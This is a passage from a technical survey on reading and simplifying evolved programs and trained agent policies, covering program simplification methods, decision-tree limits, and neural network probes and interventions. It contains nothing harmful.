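The program appears to mean "move if e÷d is greater than 2". When d is very small, e÷d is large and the forager moves. At d = 0, protected division returns 1, which is less than 2, so the forager rests. The program therefore contains an exception for food the forager has already reached, but only someone who knows how the division works will see it. Protected actions also hide exceptions. If a robot's MOVE AHEAD command does nothing when a wall is in the way, every use of it means "move ahead unless blocked".

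The primitives may also be unable to express the best policy. Poli and colleagues give the example of the exponential function, which no finite combination of x, whole numbers and the four arithmetic operations can reproduce exactly. Evolution can still find a close approximation, but its form will reflect the available operations. Adding a few primitives that turn out to be unnecessary usually doesn't slow the search much, but it can bias the search in unexpected ways.

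Memory registers also affect a program's structure. A program made of instructions can store a value in a register and use it several times, whereas a tree must repeat the whole subtree that computes it. However, an instruction can overwrite an earlier result before it is used, which leaves inactive code scattered among the working lines.

### Free programs and grammars

A grammar restricts how the components of a rule can be combined. In *Automatic Synthesis of Swarm Behavioural Rules from their Atomic Components*, Samarasinghe, Lakshika and colleagues compared grammar-guided evolution with ordinary genetic programming on simulated flocks of 150 birds. Both methods used nearly the same components, including distances, comparisons and actions such as "move towards a neighbour". The grammar allowed only rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this, otherwise do that", which could be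 nested or combined with weights.

In ordinary genetic programming, every primitive had to be usable as an argument to any function, so they all returned numbers. The six basic actions returned the numbers 1 to 6, so a program could use "move forward" as one end of a range of distances.

The grammar produced rules that people can read. In one example, a bird moves towards a neighbour more than 249 units away. If the neighbour is closer, the bird usually keeps going forward, but it moves away from the flock's centre when it is crowded. A second part of the rule, with a lower weight, makes the bird match its neighbour's velocity unless the bird is far from the centre. The ordinary program consisted of nested comparisons between distances and actions, and Samarasinghe and colleagues judged it impossible to interpret.

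It may be the simpler of the two. Its only "if" uses "move towards a neighbour" as the condition. That action always returns 2, and any number other than 0 counts as true, so the "otherwise" branch never runs. The comparisons produce numbers, but these never affect which actions run. Assuming each action takes effect when the program evaluates it, as the description of the system implies, the bird does the same four things at every step: it matches its neighbour's velocity, turns, moves forward and moves towards the neighbour. This fixed list of actions looks like a complicated set of conditions because of the closure requirement.

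Grammar-guided evolution also scored better than the ordinary method on three simple behaviours over 15 runs per method, with p-values below 0.001. For full flocking, the p-value was 0.014, which is significant at the common 5% level but not at the 1% level that Samarasinghe and colleagues had chosen. They mistakenly describe it as above 0.05. The comparison was not entirely even, because the grammar method could evolve how far and how widely each bird sees, while the experimenters set both by hand in the ordinary method. The grammar also guarantees if-then rules whatever the task, so getting one is not evidence that the behaviour naturally has that form.

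### A learned flocking rule

*Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives* (2023) offers a good test of how to read evolved constants, because the true rule is known. The researchers ran a hand-written flocking model with 1,400 birds for 25 time steps, which gave 35,000 examples of what a bird observed and the velocity it chose next. They then evolved programs to reproduce those velocities, using mutation without crossover. The programs could use 23 operations on two-dimensional vectors, including arithmetic, trigonometry, comparisons and "normalise", which scales a vector to length 1.

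In the hand-written rule, each bird adds up four influences: its own velocity V, its neighbours' velocity N, the average position F of birds in a small surrounding area, and the average position C of birds in a much larger one. The bird moves away from F to avoid collisions and towards C to stay with the flock. The rule normalises the sum and multiplies it by 5, so every bird flies at the same speed.

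The best evolved program had 21 instructions and eight numerical parameters:

| Parameter | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70,190,000 | Never used |
| 2 | −1,674,000,000 | Used only in inactive code |
| 3 | 111,800 | Its cosine supplies the factor −0.1165 |
| 4 | 8,677,000,000 | Never used |
| 5 | −1,648,000 | Used only in inactive code |
| 6 | 214.3 | Divides one group of terms |
| 7 | 542,700,000 | Used only in inactive code |
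| 8 | 4.999 | Sets the speed |

All five parameters in the millions or billions have no effect. Parameter 3 matters only through its cosine, and countless other numbers have the same cosine. The listing evidently rounds the parameter, since the cosine of exactly 111,800 is about −0.99. Anyone who copied the printed value into the program would get a different rule.

The researchers cleaned the program automatically. They converted it into a graph showing which results feed into which operations, removed every operation that could not affect the output, and replaced calculations that involved only constants with their results. Seven of the 20 instructions that store a value dropped out. The remaining rule is short:

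c = −0.1165(F+V) + (N+V)

h = 2F − V

new velocity = 4.999 × normalise(c + (C+2h)÷214.3)

This still does not look much like the original, because V appears three times and F twice. Collecting the terms makes the comparison easier. Normalising removes the overall scale, so only the ratios between the four coefficients matter, and both rules can be scaled to give N a coefficient of 1:

| Influence | Original rule | Evolved rule |
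|---|---|---|
| Own velocity, V | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| Neighbours' velocity, N | 1 | 1 |
| Positions in the small area, F | −0.094 | −0.098 |
| Positions in the large area, C | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |

The evolved rule is almost the same as the original, and it also worked well on 1,000 new simulations. The strength of collision avoidance comes from −0.1165 plus 4÷214.3, not from any single constant in the code, and −0.1165 alone would overstate it by about a fifth.

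Across earlier programs from the same run, the constants changed along with the form. Before the system found normalisation, its best program capped the velocity at 4.81. Later programs normalised the velocity and multiplied it by 4.866, then 4.978, 4.981, and finally 4.999. The multiplier kept approaching 5, so the task evidently determined its value.

The available operations and inputs also helped. "Normalise" was a single operation, and the program received the neighbours' average positions and velocities as precomputed inputs, so the original rule could be written concisely. Nobody can assume the same of a policy whose true form is unknown.

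The researchers also tried to get shorter programs by penalising the square of their length. When they counted every instruction, progress stopped as soon as the penalty took effect. They suspected that evolution needed the inactive instructions as raw material, so they changed the penalty to count only working instructions. Most flocking runs then succeeded, but their programs were no shorter.

### One threshold, written three ways

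The same study evolved rules for a model of how opinions spread. Two agents have opinions between 0 and 1. If the opinions differ by less than 0.2, the first agent moves halfway towards the second, and the second moves a quarter of the original gap towards the first. Otherwise, neither opinion changes. Three successful runs reproduced this threshold, but none of their programs contains the number 0.2.

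One program tests whether two quantities that depend on the gap between the opinions are equal. The system treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.001, and these two are that close only when the gap is below about 0.2. The threshold therefore depends on the tolerance that the researchers built into the equality test. The same program has two parameters, −44.4 and 0.08822, that have no meaning separately. Their product is about −3.9, and dividing the gap by it gives roughly the quarter of the gap that the second agent moves.

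A second program, which reproduced the original almost perfectly, squares the reciprocal of the gap and checks whether the result exceeds 24.9944. This is the same threshold, since a gap of 0.2 gives 1÷0.2² = 25. When the gap is too large, the program divides by a constant of about 1.4×10¹⁹, which makes the change in opinion practically zero. A third program adds a small multiple of the gap to a multiple of its reciprocal and compares the total with 1.2694, which also corresponds to a gap of 0.2.

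These constants depend on how each program happened to be built, but together they produce a threshold that reflects the task. The reliable way to find that threshold is to feed in many pairs of opinions and see where the output changes. The researchers did something similar by plotting the output for every pair of opinions between 0 and 1. One plot showed when the evolving program had learned to move the first agent twice as far as the second.

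### Decision trees have primitives too

Converting a policy into a more readable form leaves the problem in place, because readable forms are also built from a limited set of pieces. Most decision trees use axis-aligned splits, which test one variable at a time (e.g. "is d less than 8?"). An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several variables.

Suppose the forager's energy e is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the distance d is a whole number from 1 to 20. The rule "move if d is less than 2e" needs one oblique split, d−2e < 0, and two leaves. A tree with only axis-aligned splits needs at least 20 leaves to match it exactly.

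The 200 possible situations form a grid, with e along one side and d along the other. For each value of e, the last cell where the forager moves is (e, 2e−1), and the first where it rests is (e, 2e), so MOVE and REST have ten boundary cells each. Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a rectangle, so a leaf that contains two opposite corners of a smaller rectangle also contains the other two.

1. Take two MOVE boundary cells, (a, 2a−1) and (b, 2b−1), with a less than b. A leaf containing both would also contain (a, 2b−1). Since b is at least a+1, 2b−1 is at least 2a+1, and the forager rests there. The leaf would need to give two different actions, which is impossible.
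2. Take two REST boundary cells, (a, 2a) and (b, 2b), again with a less than b. A leaf containing both would also contain (b, 2a). Since 2a is less than 2b, the forager moves there, so the leaf would again need two actions.
3. A MOVE cell and a REST cell cannot share a leaf either. The 20 boundary cells therefore need 20 different leaves.

Twenty leaves are also enough, because the tree can first separate the ten values of e and then split each group once on d. With n energy levels and distances up to 2n, the same argument gives 2n leaves, so measuring energy more finely makes the tree larger even though the rule stays the same. If e and d are continuous, no finite axis-aligned tree can reproduce the sloping boundary exactly.

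A smaller tree with 10 leaves can approximate the policy by grouping the energy levels into five pairs and using one distance threshold for each pair. It gets two situations wrong per pair, and all ten errors lie along the boundary. If all 200 situations are equally common, its fidelity is 95%. However, a reader would see five separate thresholds instead of the policy's single ratio.

Oblique splits solve this problem because they can express the ratio directly, which is one reason to consider them when copying trained policies into trees. Another solution is to add d÷e as an input, so that an ordinary axis-aligned tree needs only the test "is d÷e less than 2?". Someone has to suspect that the ratio matters before adding it, but the 20-leaf tree provides a clue, because its distance threshold rises by 2 each time the energy rises by 1.

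## Simplifying an evolved program

Software can automate the algebra that cut the forager's rule from 23 nodes to 7, and it can find reductions that algebra misses. Some simplification methods guarantee that the program will take the same action on every possible input, some guarantee this only on the cases they test, and some deliberately accept small changes in behaviour.

### Removing unused instructions

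The safest method deletes instructions whose results the program never uses. Suppose the forager's policy is a list of instructions. R1 holds its energy e, R2 holds the distance d, and it moves if R0 ends up above zero:

```
1  R3 = R1 + R1
2  R4 = R1 × R2
3  R0 = R4 − R2
4  R4 = R3 ÷ R2
5  R0 = R3 − R2
```

The simplifier works backwards from the last line, keeping a list of the registers whose values still matter. At first the list contains only R0. When a line writes to a listed register, the simplifier keeps the line, takes that register off the list and adds the registers that the line reads. It deletes every other line.

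Line 5 writes to R0, so it stays, and the list becomes R2 and R3. Lines 4 and 2 write to R4, and line 3 writes to R0. Neither register is on the list, so the simplifier deletes all three lines. Line 1 writes to R3, so it stays. The two remaining lines compute 2e−d, so the forager moves if d is less than 2e.

This takes one pass, needs no test data and preserves the output on every input, provided the starting list is complete. If registers keep their values from one time step to the next, R4 might be the agent's memory, in which case the list must include it. Instructions that act on the world must also stay, even if nothing reads their results.

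The method does little for trees, where every node passes its result to its parent. Banzhaf and Bakurov note that most of the surplus code in trees, such as a multiplication by 1, runs without changing the result.

### Rewriting with algebraic rules

A rewriting system can remove that kind of code by applying a list of rules to the tree, each with a pattern and a replacement. Kinzett, Johnston and Zhang use 14 rules in *Numerical Simplification for Bloat Control and Analysis of Building Blocks*, including A−A → 0, A×1 → A and A÷A → 1, where A is any subtree. Their system starts at the leaves and applies rules at each node until none fits. These 14 rules, plus one for IFGT, can shorten the forager's rule from 23 nodes to 7.

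The system checks whether two subtrees match by computing a number, called a hash, from the operations and inputs in each one. It treats subtrees with the same hash as equal. Different subtrees occasionally share a hash, so there is a small risk that the system cancels subtrees that don't match.

The rules must also hold for the program's primitives. The list contains 0÷A → 0, which would be wrong for the forager because its protected division makes 0÷0 equal to 1. The expression (e−e)÷d is therefore 1 when the forager has reached its food and 0 otherwise. An evolved program could use this expression to test for arrival, and applying the rule would remove the test.

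A fixed list of rules also misses reductions that need an intermediate step. The expression (e+d)−d equals e, but none of the 14 rules fits it. Regrouping it as e+(d−d) would let the other rules reduce it to e. However, regrouping doesn't shorten the expression by itself, and a system that can regroup in both directions may loop forever.

Equality saturation, a technique from compiler design, solves this by keeping every form it finds. It stores them in an equality graph, or e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions into classes:

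1. The graph starts with a separate class for each of e, d, e+d and (e+d)−d.
2. The regrouping rule adds d−d in a new class and puts e+(d−d) in the same class as (e+d)−d.
3. The rule A−A → 0 merges the class of d−d with the class of 0, so e+(d−d) can now also be written as e+0.
4. The rule A+0 → A merges the class of e+0 with the class of e.

The class that began with (e+d)−d now also contains e. In the final step, extraction, the system picks the best form according to a cost function. If that function counts nodes, the system picks e. *e-boost* (2025) stresses that the quality of the result depends directly on this choice.

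When no rule can add anything new, the graph is saturated and contains every form the rules can reach. According to *rEGGression* (2025), saturation is often impossible because some rules can make the graph infinitely large. In *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs*, De França and Kronberger (2025) apply only one round of rules after adding new expressions, since further rounds can make the graph grow exponentially. Stopping early may miss the shortest form, but it cannot produce a wrong one if the rules are correct.

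### A test that is redundant only in context

This 11-node program defeats all the rules above:

IFGT(e, d, IFGT(e+e, d, MOVE, REST), REST)

It contains no constants, and nothing cancels. The inner test can succeed or fail when it stands alone, so the inner IFGT is not equivalent to MOVE. But the program reaches the inner test only when e is greater than d. Since d is never negative, e must then be above zero, so e+e is greater than e and therefore greater than d. The inner test always succeeds, and the program reduces to 5 nodes:

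IFGT(e, d, MOVE, REST)

| Distance to food | Whole program | Inner IFGT alone |
|---|---|---|
| d < e | MOVE | MOVE |
| e ≤ d < 2e | REST | MOVE |
| d ≥ 2e | REST | REST |

A rewriting system would have to carry the condition e > d into the inner branch and combine it with the fact that d is never negative to find this reduction. Ordinary rules replace a subtree only with an expression that equals it for all inputs.

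### Comparing outputs on test cases

Instead of reasoning about the code, a simplifier can run it and look for subtrees that give the same outputs. Banzhaf and Bakurov's method takes a tree and a set of training cases:

1. Run the tree on every case and record the outputs of every subtree.
2. Measure the distance between the outputs of each pair of subtrees, and list the pairs whose distance is zero after rounding to five decimals.
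3. Take the largest subtree on the list and replace it with the smallest one that has the same outputs.
4. Remove the replaced subtree and everything inside it from the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

The method needs no algebraic rules and can match subtrees on distant branches, such as 3×X and X+X+X. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 253 pairs of subtrees in a 23-node tree to 499,500 in a 1,000-node tree.

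The method would not find the 5-node version of the forager's program, because that version isn't one of the program's subtrees. If no test case has d between e and 2e, the whole program and its inner IFGT agree on every case, so the method would wrongly replace the program with the inner IFGT. The resulting forager would walk up to twice as far for food.

*Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing* (Aldeia, de França and La Cava, 2024) describes a system that builds a table of replacements during evolution. Its hashing scheme tends to give subtrees with similar outputs the same 256-bit code, and the system replaces a subtree with the smallest one that shares its code if their outputs are close enough. In a run on the Yacht dataset, it replaced log(exp(x₂)) with the equivalent x₂, and max(x₅², x₀) with x₅², which is correct only because x₅²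 was always larger in that data. In a policy, the same method could remove a "max" that never matters in the test cases but is a safeguard for a rare situation.

### Exact and approximate phenotypes

Banzhaf and Bakurov used their method to measure how much of an evolved tree is phenotype, the part that determines behaviour. They evolved formulas for five real-world prediction tasks with 103 to 1,005 examples each, including house prices, how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, and concrete strength. Each run evolved 100 trees for 100 generations, using the four arithmetic operations and no depth limit. They did 30 runs with mostly crossover and 30 with mostly mutation. The simplified trees never went back into the population, so they could not affect evolution.

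For the exact phenotype, Banzhaf and Bakurov required a replacement to give the same outputs on the training data. For approximate phenotypes, they also allowed replacements with similar outputs. They set the tolerance at the 2.5th, 5th, 10th or 20th percentile of the distances between subtrees in the same tree. At the 20th percentile, the closest fifth of subtree pairs counted as equal, however different their outputs were.

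| | Exact phenotype | Approximate phenotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Average size compared with the full tree | 2 to 3 times smaller | 10 to 20 times smaller |
| Outputs on the training data | Same, apart from rounding errors in about 1% of cases | Different, more so at higher tolerances |
| Average error of the population | Essentially unchanged | Lower |
| Error of the best tree | Essentially unchanged | Almost no improvement during the run at high tolerances |

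Approximation lowered the population's average error on both training and test data. Many evolved trees are poor predictors, and reducing one to a single variable or constant may simply prevent extreme predictions. The best trees became less accurate because approximation removed details they depended on.

In one of the best trees for predicting the slump of concrete (how far a wet sample sinks), the exact phenotype left out a subtree that the program multiplied by zero. The 2.5% tolerance removed nothing more. At 5% and above, the whole tree collapsed to a single node, which Banzhaf and Bakurov concede is of little use. A reduction of 10 to 20 times therefore doesn't mean that the tree contained a readable version of the same formula. The reduction of 2 to 3 times is better evidence of surplus code, but even the exact phenotypes grew during evolution, so they may still contain some.

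### Tolerances and statistical tests

Kinzett and colleagues remove code whose contribution is small. While their system scores a program on the training data, every node records its lowest and highest values. The system then makes two kinds of cut, usually with a tolerance of 0.001:

- If a node's values vary by less than 0.001 times its own smallest absolute value, a constant replaces it. A node that ranges from 2.0000 to 2.0015 becomes 2.00075.
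- If one side of an addition or subtraction varies by less than 0.001 times the smallest absolute value of the result, the system deletes that side.

In their example of a deletion, one side of a sum ranges from 0.020 to 0.027, and the sum is never closer to zero than −7.3. The side varies by 0.007, which is less than 0.0073, a thousandth of 7.3, so the rule deletes it. Deleting it shifts the sum by 0.020 to 0.027, about three to four times the variation that the rule tested but still small next to 7.3.

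The rest of the program can magnify a small local change. Suppose s ranges from 0.020 to 0.027 and x is always about 100. In (x+s)−x, the system can delete s because it is negligible next to 100, but the expression then gives 0 instead of s. Kinzett and colleagues acknowledge that checking only local effects will sometimes harm the whole program.

A statistical test checks whether a subtree improves the results by more than chance would explain. Rockett (2020) uses permutation tests to decide which subtrees to remove and confirms the removals on separate validation data. In a simple version, the experimenter records the program's error on each test case with and without the subtree. If the subtree makes no difference, the labels "with" and "without" are interchangeable. The experimenter repeatedly swaps them at random in some of the cases and counts how often the "with" label shows an advantage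 at least as large as the real one. If this happens often, the evidence that the subtree helps is weak, and the simplifier removes the subtree.

Evidence that a subtree matters may be weak only because there are too few test cases. Suppose a subtree lowers the error in all four test cases. Random swapping reproduces that advantage one time in 16, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. If the subtree lowered the error in all of ten cases, random swapping would reproduce the advantage only one time in 1,024. A subtree that matters in one situation in a thousand will usually fail the test unless the cases include that situation.

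### Deleting code at random

The simplest search deletes part of the program, runs it again and keeps the deletion if the results stay the same. *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (Spector and Helmuth, 2014) applies this method to programs in Push, a language designed for evolving programs. Push instructions take their inputs from stacks of values, and they can appear in any order as long as the program's parentheses balance. Deleting an instruction therefore never stops a program from running.

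At each step, the simplifier has an 80% chance of removing one or two random items (instructions, constants or bracketed blocks). Otherwise, it removes the parentheses inside a random item. It keeps the new program only if the error on every test case is unchanged. Spector and Helmuth ran the simplifier for 10,000 steps at a time on programs for four tasks, including binary multiplication and counting words, and found that it reliably made the programs smaller.

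Removing two items at once helps with code that cancels out. If a program adds e and later subtracts it, removing either operation alone changes the result, but removing both does not. The search can still get stuck when more than two items must be removed together.

A version for trees could replace a subtree with one of its own branches. In the forager's 11-node program, replacing the inner IFGT with MOVE leaves every action unchanged and gives the 5-node rule. Because the search checks the behaviour of the whole program, it finds this reduction without any analysis of why the inner test is redundant. The result also depends heavily on the test cases. If none has d between e and 2e, the search could also delete the outer test and produce the wrong rule.

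Two programs can have equal errors but different outputs. If the correct answer is 5, a program that answers 3 and one that answers 7 are both wrong by 2. When both programs are right on every case, their outputs are the same. The outputs can differ more if the simplifier compares only total scores, as some methods for pruning decision trees do with the return.

### Do simplified programs generalise better?

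*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) tested whether deleting code from evolved programs helps them handle new inputs. The study used about 900 Push programs evolved for 24 introductory programming exercises. All the programs passed every training case, but only some also passed a set of unseen cases.

They compared five versions of the search. One worked directly on the program, as Spector and Helmuth's did. The other four worked on the list of genes from which the system builds the program, switching off up to four genes at a time. Some of these could also switch genes back on or replace them with instructions that do nothing. Each version simplified every program 100 times, in runs of 10,000 steps.

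Most programs shrank to half their size or less. The share that passed the unseen cases rose from 65% to 76%, and the five versions did not differ significantly on this measure. The outcomes, counted over all the simplified programs, were as follows:

| | Failed unseen cases after | Passed unseen cases after |
|---|---|---|
| Failed unseen cases before | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Passed unseen cases before | 3,735 | 289,265 |

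Simplifying a failing program produced a passing one about a third of the time, while simplifying a passing program broke it just over 1% of the time. Failing programs were much more likely to pass if they had fewer than about 25 elements after simplification. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that large programs contain pieces that fit individual training cases without capturing the general rule. The link with size is only a correlation, however, and harder exercises may also need longer programs.

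These odds are good for anyone who wants a working program, and Helmuth and colleagues recommend always simplifying Push programs after evolution. But a program that passes the unseen cases only after simplification must behave differently from the original. Nearly 13% of all simplifications either made a failing program pass those cases or made a passing one fail. Others may have changed outputs without changing whether the program passed. A simplified program can therefore mislead a researcher who wants to know what the evolved program does, even if the simplified version works better.

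The risk also varies between programs. One of the six solutions to an exercise called Double Letters passed the unseen cases before simplification. The search worked directly on this program and simplified it 100 times. All 100 results matched the original on every training case, but only 37 still passed the unseen cases.

### Simplifying during evolution or afterwards

Simplifying programs during a run saves computing time because smaller programs are faster to score. Kinzett and colleagues evolved programs to classify images of coins and faces, and to classify wines by their chemical measurements. They simplified the population every four generations. Algebraic rules cut computing time by 19% to 40%, and numerical simplification cut it by 25% to 54%. Overall, accuracy did not differ from that of runs without simplification.

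Aldeia and colleagues simplified every new program in runs on six prediction tasks. Error on unseen data fell by a median of about 20% compared with runs from the same random seed without simplification. The final formulas were no shorter, but they had fewer complicated functions nested inside one another. Aldeia and colleagues suggest that removing surplus code made room for useful code within the size limit. But most runs took longer because the system refitted the constants after each simplification.

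Simplifying too often can remove code that later mutations would have made useful. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) gives the example x×x − x×x. Simplification turns it into 0, but a single mutation could have turned it into x×x − x×y. PySR, a popular tool for finding formulas, therefore applies several mutations and crossovers between simplifications.

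The effect on diversity is less clear. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's runs, the 100 trees in a population reduced to about 15 to 25 different approximate phenotypes after 40 to 50 generations. Feeding those back would have filled the population with duplicates. Kinzett and colleagues found that simplification destroyed some common subtrees but also created new ones, which they believe made up for the loss. Their evidence for this is mainly images of representative runs.

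E-graphs may help avoid duplicates without discarding useful code. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (de França and Kronberger, 2025) cites a finding that up to 60% of the formulas a search evaluates are equivalent to earlier ones. De França and Kronberger's two systems store equivalent forms together, so evolution can mutate any of them but needs to score only one. This was enough for the earlier system, otherwise a basic form of genetic programming, to compete with leading tools on small formulas.

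Someone who wants to understand an already evolved policy should simplify a copy and keep the original for comparison, because cuts that only approximately preserve the program's behavior may make the copy an inaccurate description of the original. Making such cuts during evolution changes which policy evolves, but cannot misrepresent the final one, because the shortened program is the one that goes on to compete.

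### Why agreement on test cases is not proof

De França and Kronberger point out that agreement on a limited set of data shows that two programs are similar but doesn't prove they are equivalent. If the forager's energy and distance are whole numbers with only 200 possible combinations, agreement on all 200 proves equivalence, but if they can take any value in a range, no finite set of tests covers every combination.

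Random testing can put an upper bound on how often two programs disagree. If they agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to inputs drawn differently, and random testing can miss exceptions at single points. For example, a rule that differs from the original only at d = 0 will pass almost any random test that draws distances from a continuous range, even though a forager that reaches its food will encounter that exception regularly.

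### Why no method always finds the shortest program

If programs can contain loops, no procedure can find the shortest equivalent of every program. If such a procedure existed, we could use it to tell whether any program P stops. We would build a policy Q that runs P, ignores the result and then rests. If P eventually stops, Q always rests, and its shortest equivalent is the single node REST. If P runs forever, Q never acts, so its shortest equivalent must be something else. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether any given program stops.

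Formulas without loops can have the same problem. Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can always decide whether a formula equals zero everywhere, if formulas may combine arithmetic with sines, exponentials, absolute values and certain constants.

The forager's programs avoid both problems because they use only arithmetic and comparisons. A simplifier could list every shorter program and check each one for equivalence, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. Practical methods instead return the shortest program they find, which may not be the shortest possible. Repeated runs of the Push simplifier on the same program can produce results of different sizes.

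## Why trained networks are hard to read, and what can be found inside them

Evolved programs can be simplified by removing parts that do nothing or cancel each other out, but trained networks rarely have such parts. Training adjusts all the weights together, so almost every weight has some small effect on the output, and no single line or branch corresponds to a step in the decision. Researchers therefore learn more by measuring and altering a network's activity while it runs than by reading its weights.

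### The same policy in different weights

Suppose a small network controls the forager. It has two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. Each computes a weighted sum of the energy e and the distance d, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Units of this type are called rectified-linear units, or ReLUs:

h1 = max(0, 2e − d)

h2 = max(0, d − 2e)

The forager moves if h1 − h2 is above zero, which happens exactly when d is less than 2e.

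Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, leaves the behaviour unchanged. A layer of 64 units has 64! (about 10⁸⁹) equivalent orderings. Rescaling gives more variants. Multiplying the weights into h1 by 10 turns it into max(0, 20e − 10d), which is ten times as large as before, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 restores the original output. Any positive factor works. A weight of 20 therefore means little by itself, and two networks with identical behaviour can have weights that look unrelated.

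ReLUs also split the policy into pieces. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off across a line. Between these lines, no unit switches, so the network's output is a linear formula. A single layer of n units can create up to 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 such regions, which is 2,081 for 64 units, and more inputs or layers allow far more. A trained forager might move if d < 1.9e + 0.4 when its energy is below 5, and if d < 2.1e − 0.6 when its energy is above 5, with other variations in other regions. Each formula is easy to read, but someone with the full list would have to notice that they all approximate d < 2e.

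### Shared units and memory

A network can represent more quantities than it has units. For example, two units can represent three quantities if the first quantity sets the units to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87). If only one quantity is present at a time, later layers can compute which one it is. But the first unit responds to all three quantities, so no single label describes it.

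One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to an agent that must work out which objects belong in which buckets. When the agent tried to put a triangle in bucket 2, the features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were active together. After the game rejected that move, the agent chose bucket 3, and the "bucket 3" features became active instead. The features track the agent's choices, but this doesn't show that they cause those choices.

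Recurrent networks also carry numbers from one time step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. Some researchers convert this memory into a finite-state machine, while others look for meaningful quantities in it.

### How small can a policy be?

Some of a network's size is unnecessary for the task. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, on simulated walking and running tasks. Their linear policy for a simulated humanoid scored about 6,400 points, and a neural network scored about 6,500. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht reached more than 11,500 points with a linear policy. Their method tries small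 random changes to the weights and moves the policy towards the changes that score better.

Mania and colleagues' results varied considerably between random seeds, and Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained from the usual narrow range of starting positions coped badly with disturbances. A linear policy can also be hard to read. The humanoid's has 6,392 weights, one for each pairing of its 376 sensor readings with its 17 motor commands.

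In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2019) trained networks of 6 to 18 neurons to play Atari games. The networks scored 1,250 on Q*bert and 320 on Seaquest, compared with 10,596 and 5,286 for the 2015 DQN. A separate algorithm compressed the screen into a code before the neurons received it, so much of the processing happened outside the network.

Later results are also mixed. The logistic regression that outscored a DQN on LunarLander shows that a simple policy can still perform better on an easy control task. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared networks on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. Networks with memory performed best with two to four layers, while those without it benefited from more layers but still performed worse. Both types improved with larger computing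 budgets. The shallower networks had wider layers to use the same amount of computation, so having fewer layers did not make the policy smaller.

### Probes and interventions

To look for a rule inside a network, researchers start with a guess about what it might compute, such as the distance to the nearest food. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent and record both its internal activity and the true value of the quantity.
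2. Train a probe, usually a simple linear model, to predict the quantity from the activity, and test it on new episodes.
3. Train a similar probe on the raw observations. If it does equally well, the first probe may have worked out the quantity for itself.
4. Change the activity so that the probe gives a different answer, leave the observation alone, and check whether the agent's action changes as predicted.

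The fourth step is essential because a network can contain information it never uses. Suppose the forager's network also receives the temperature, and a third hidden unit copies it but has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe can read the temperature perfectly from that unit, but changing the unit never affects the action. A probe can also succeed by relying on a correlation. If cold weather always drains the forager's energy, a probe could predict the temperature from the energy alone.

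The choice of which quantity to probe for also matters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a network trained to predict moves in a board game may more naturally represent pieces as "mine" and "theirs" than as black and white. A probe for black and white could then miss information that is there.

A probe can successfully decode information that plays little causal role in a network's predictions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studied networks that predict the next move in a chess game. Probes could decode the position of the pieces, but feeding the networks moves chosen to corrupt the decoded position was not an effective way to make them predict illegal moves. The decoded position was also more accurate than the networks' own predictions.

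*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in agents built on three language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the agent had to cross a 5×5 grid and could see only neighbouring cells. The probe predicted the value of each move, measured by the shortest remaining route on the part of the map seen so far. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the agent chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. However, a map of the observed cells could also be decoded from the same activity, so the probe may have done part of the route-finding itself. If so, the results would overstate how often the agents had worked out the best move but did not use it.

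Pushing the activity in the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the agents' choices. Luo and colleagues then looked for a direction in another way. For the grid, they compared matched observations in which one cell was either blocked or free, and fitted a matrix B so that Δh ≈ BΔv, where Δh is the change in activity and Δv is the change in the moves' values. To raise the value of a move, they added the corresponding BΔv to the activity. This influenced choices more consistently, especially in later layers, so the best direction for reading a quantity may not be the best one for changing it. In a simulated shopping task, the second method raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

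Researchers can also change the network's input instead of its activity. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) altered one feature at a time in states of the survival game Crafter and recorded how the estimate of future reward changed. They concluded that the part of the network making this estimate had learned a model of the game. That part doesn't choose the actions, though, and changing the input doesn't reveal which internal quantity the effect depends on.

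### Finding plans in a Sokoban network

The most thorough attempt to read a game-playing network concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 area with walls. The agent cannot pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The usual version has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the squares of the board.

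The DRC learns from rewards alone, without a simulator for trying out moves in advance. Even so, it solves more levels if it has time to run before its first move. Planning ahead would explain this, but so might a collection of rules of thumb.

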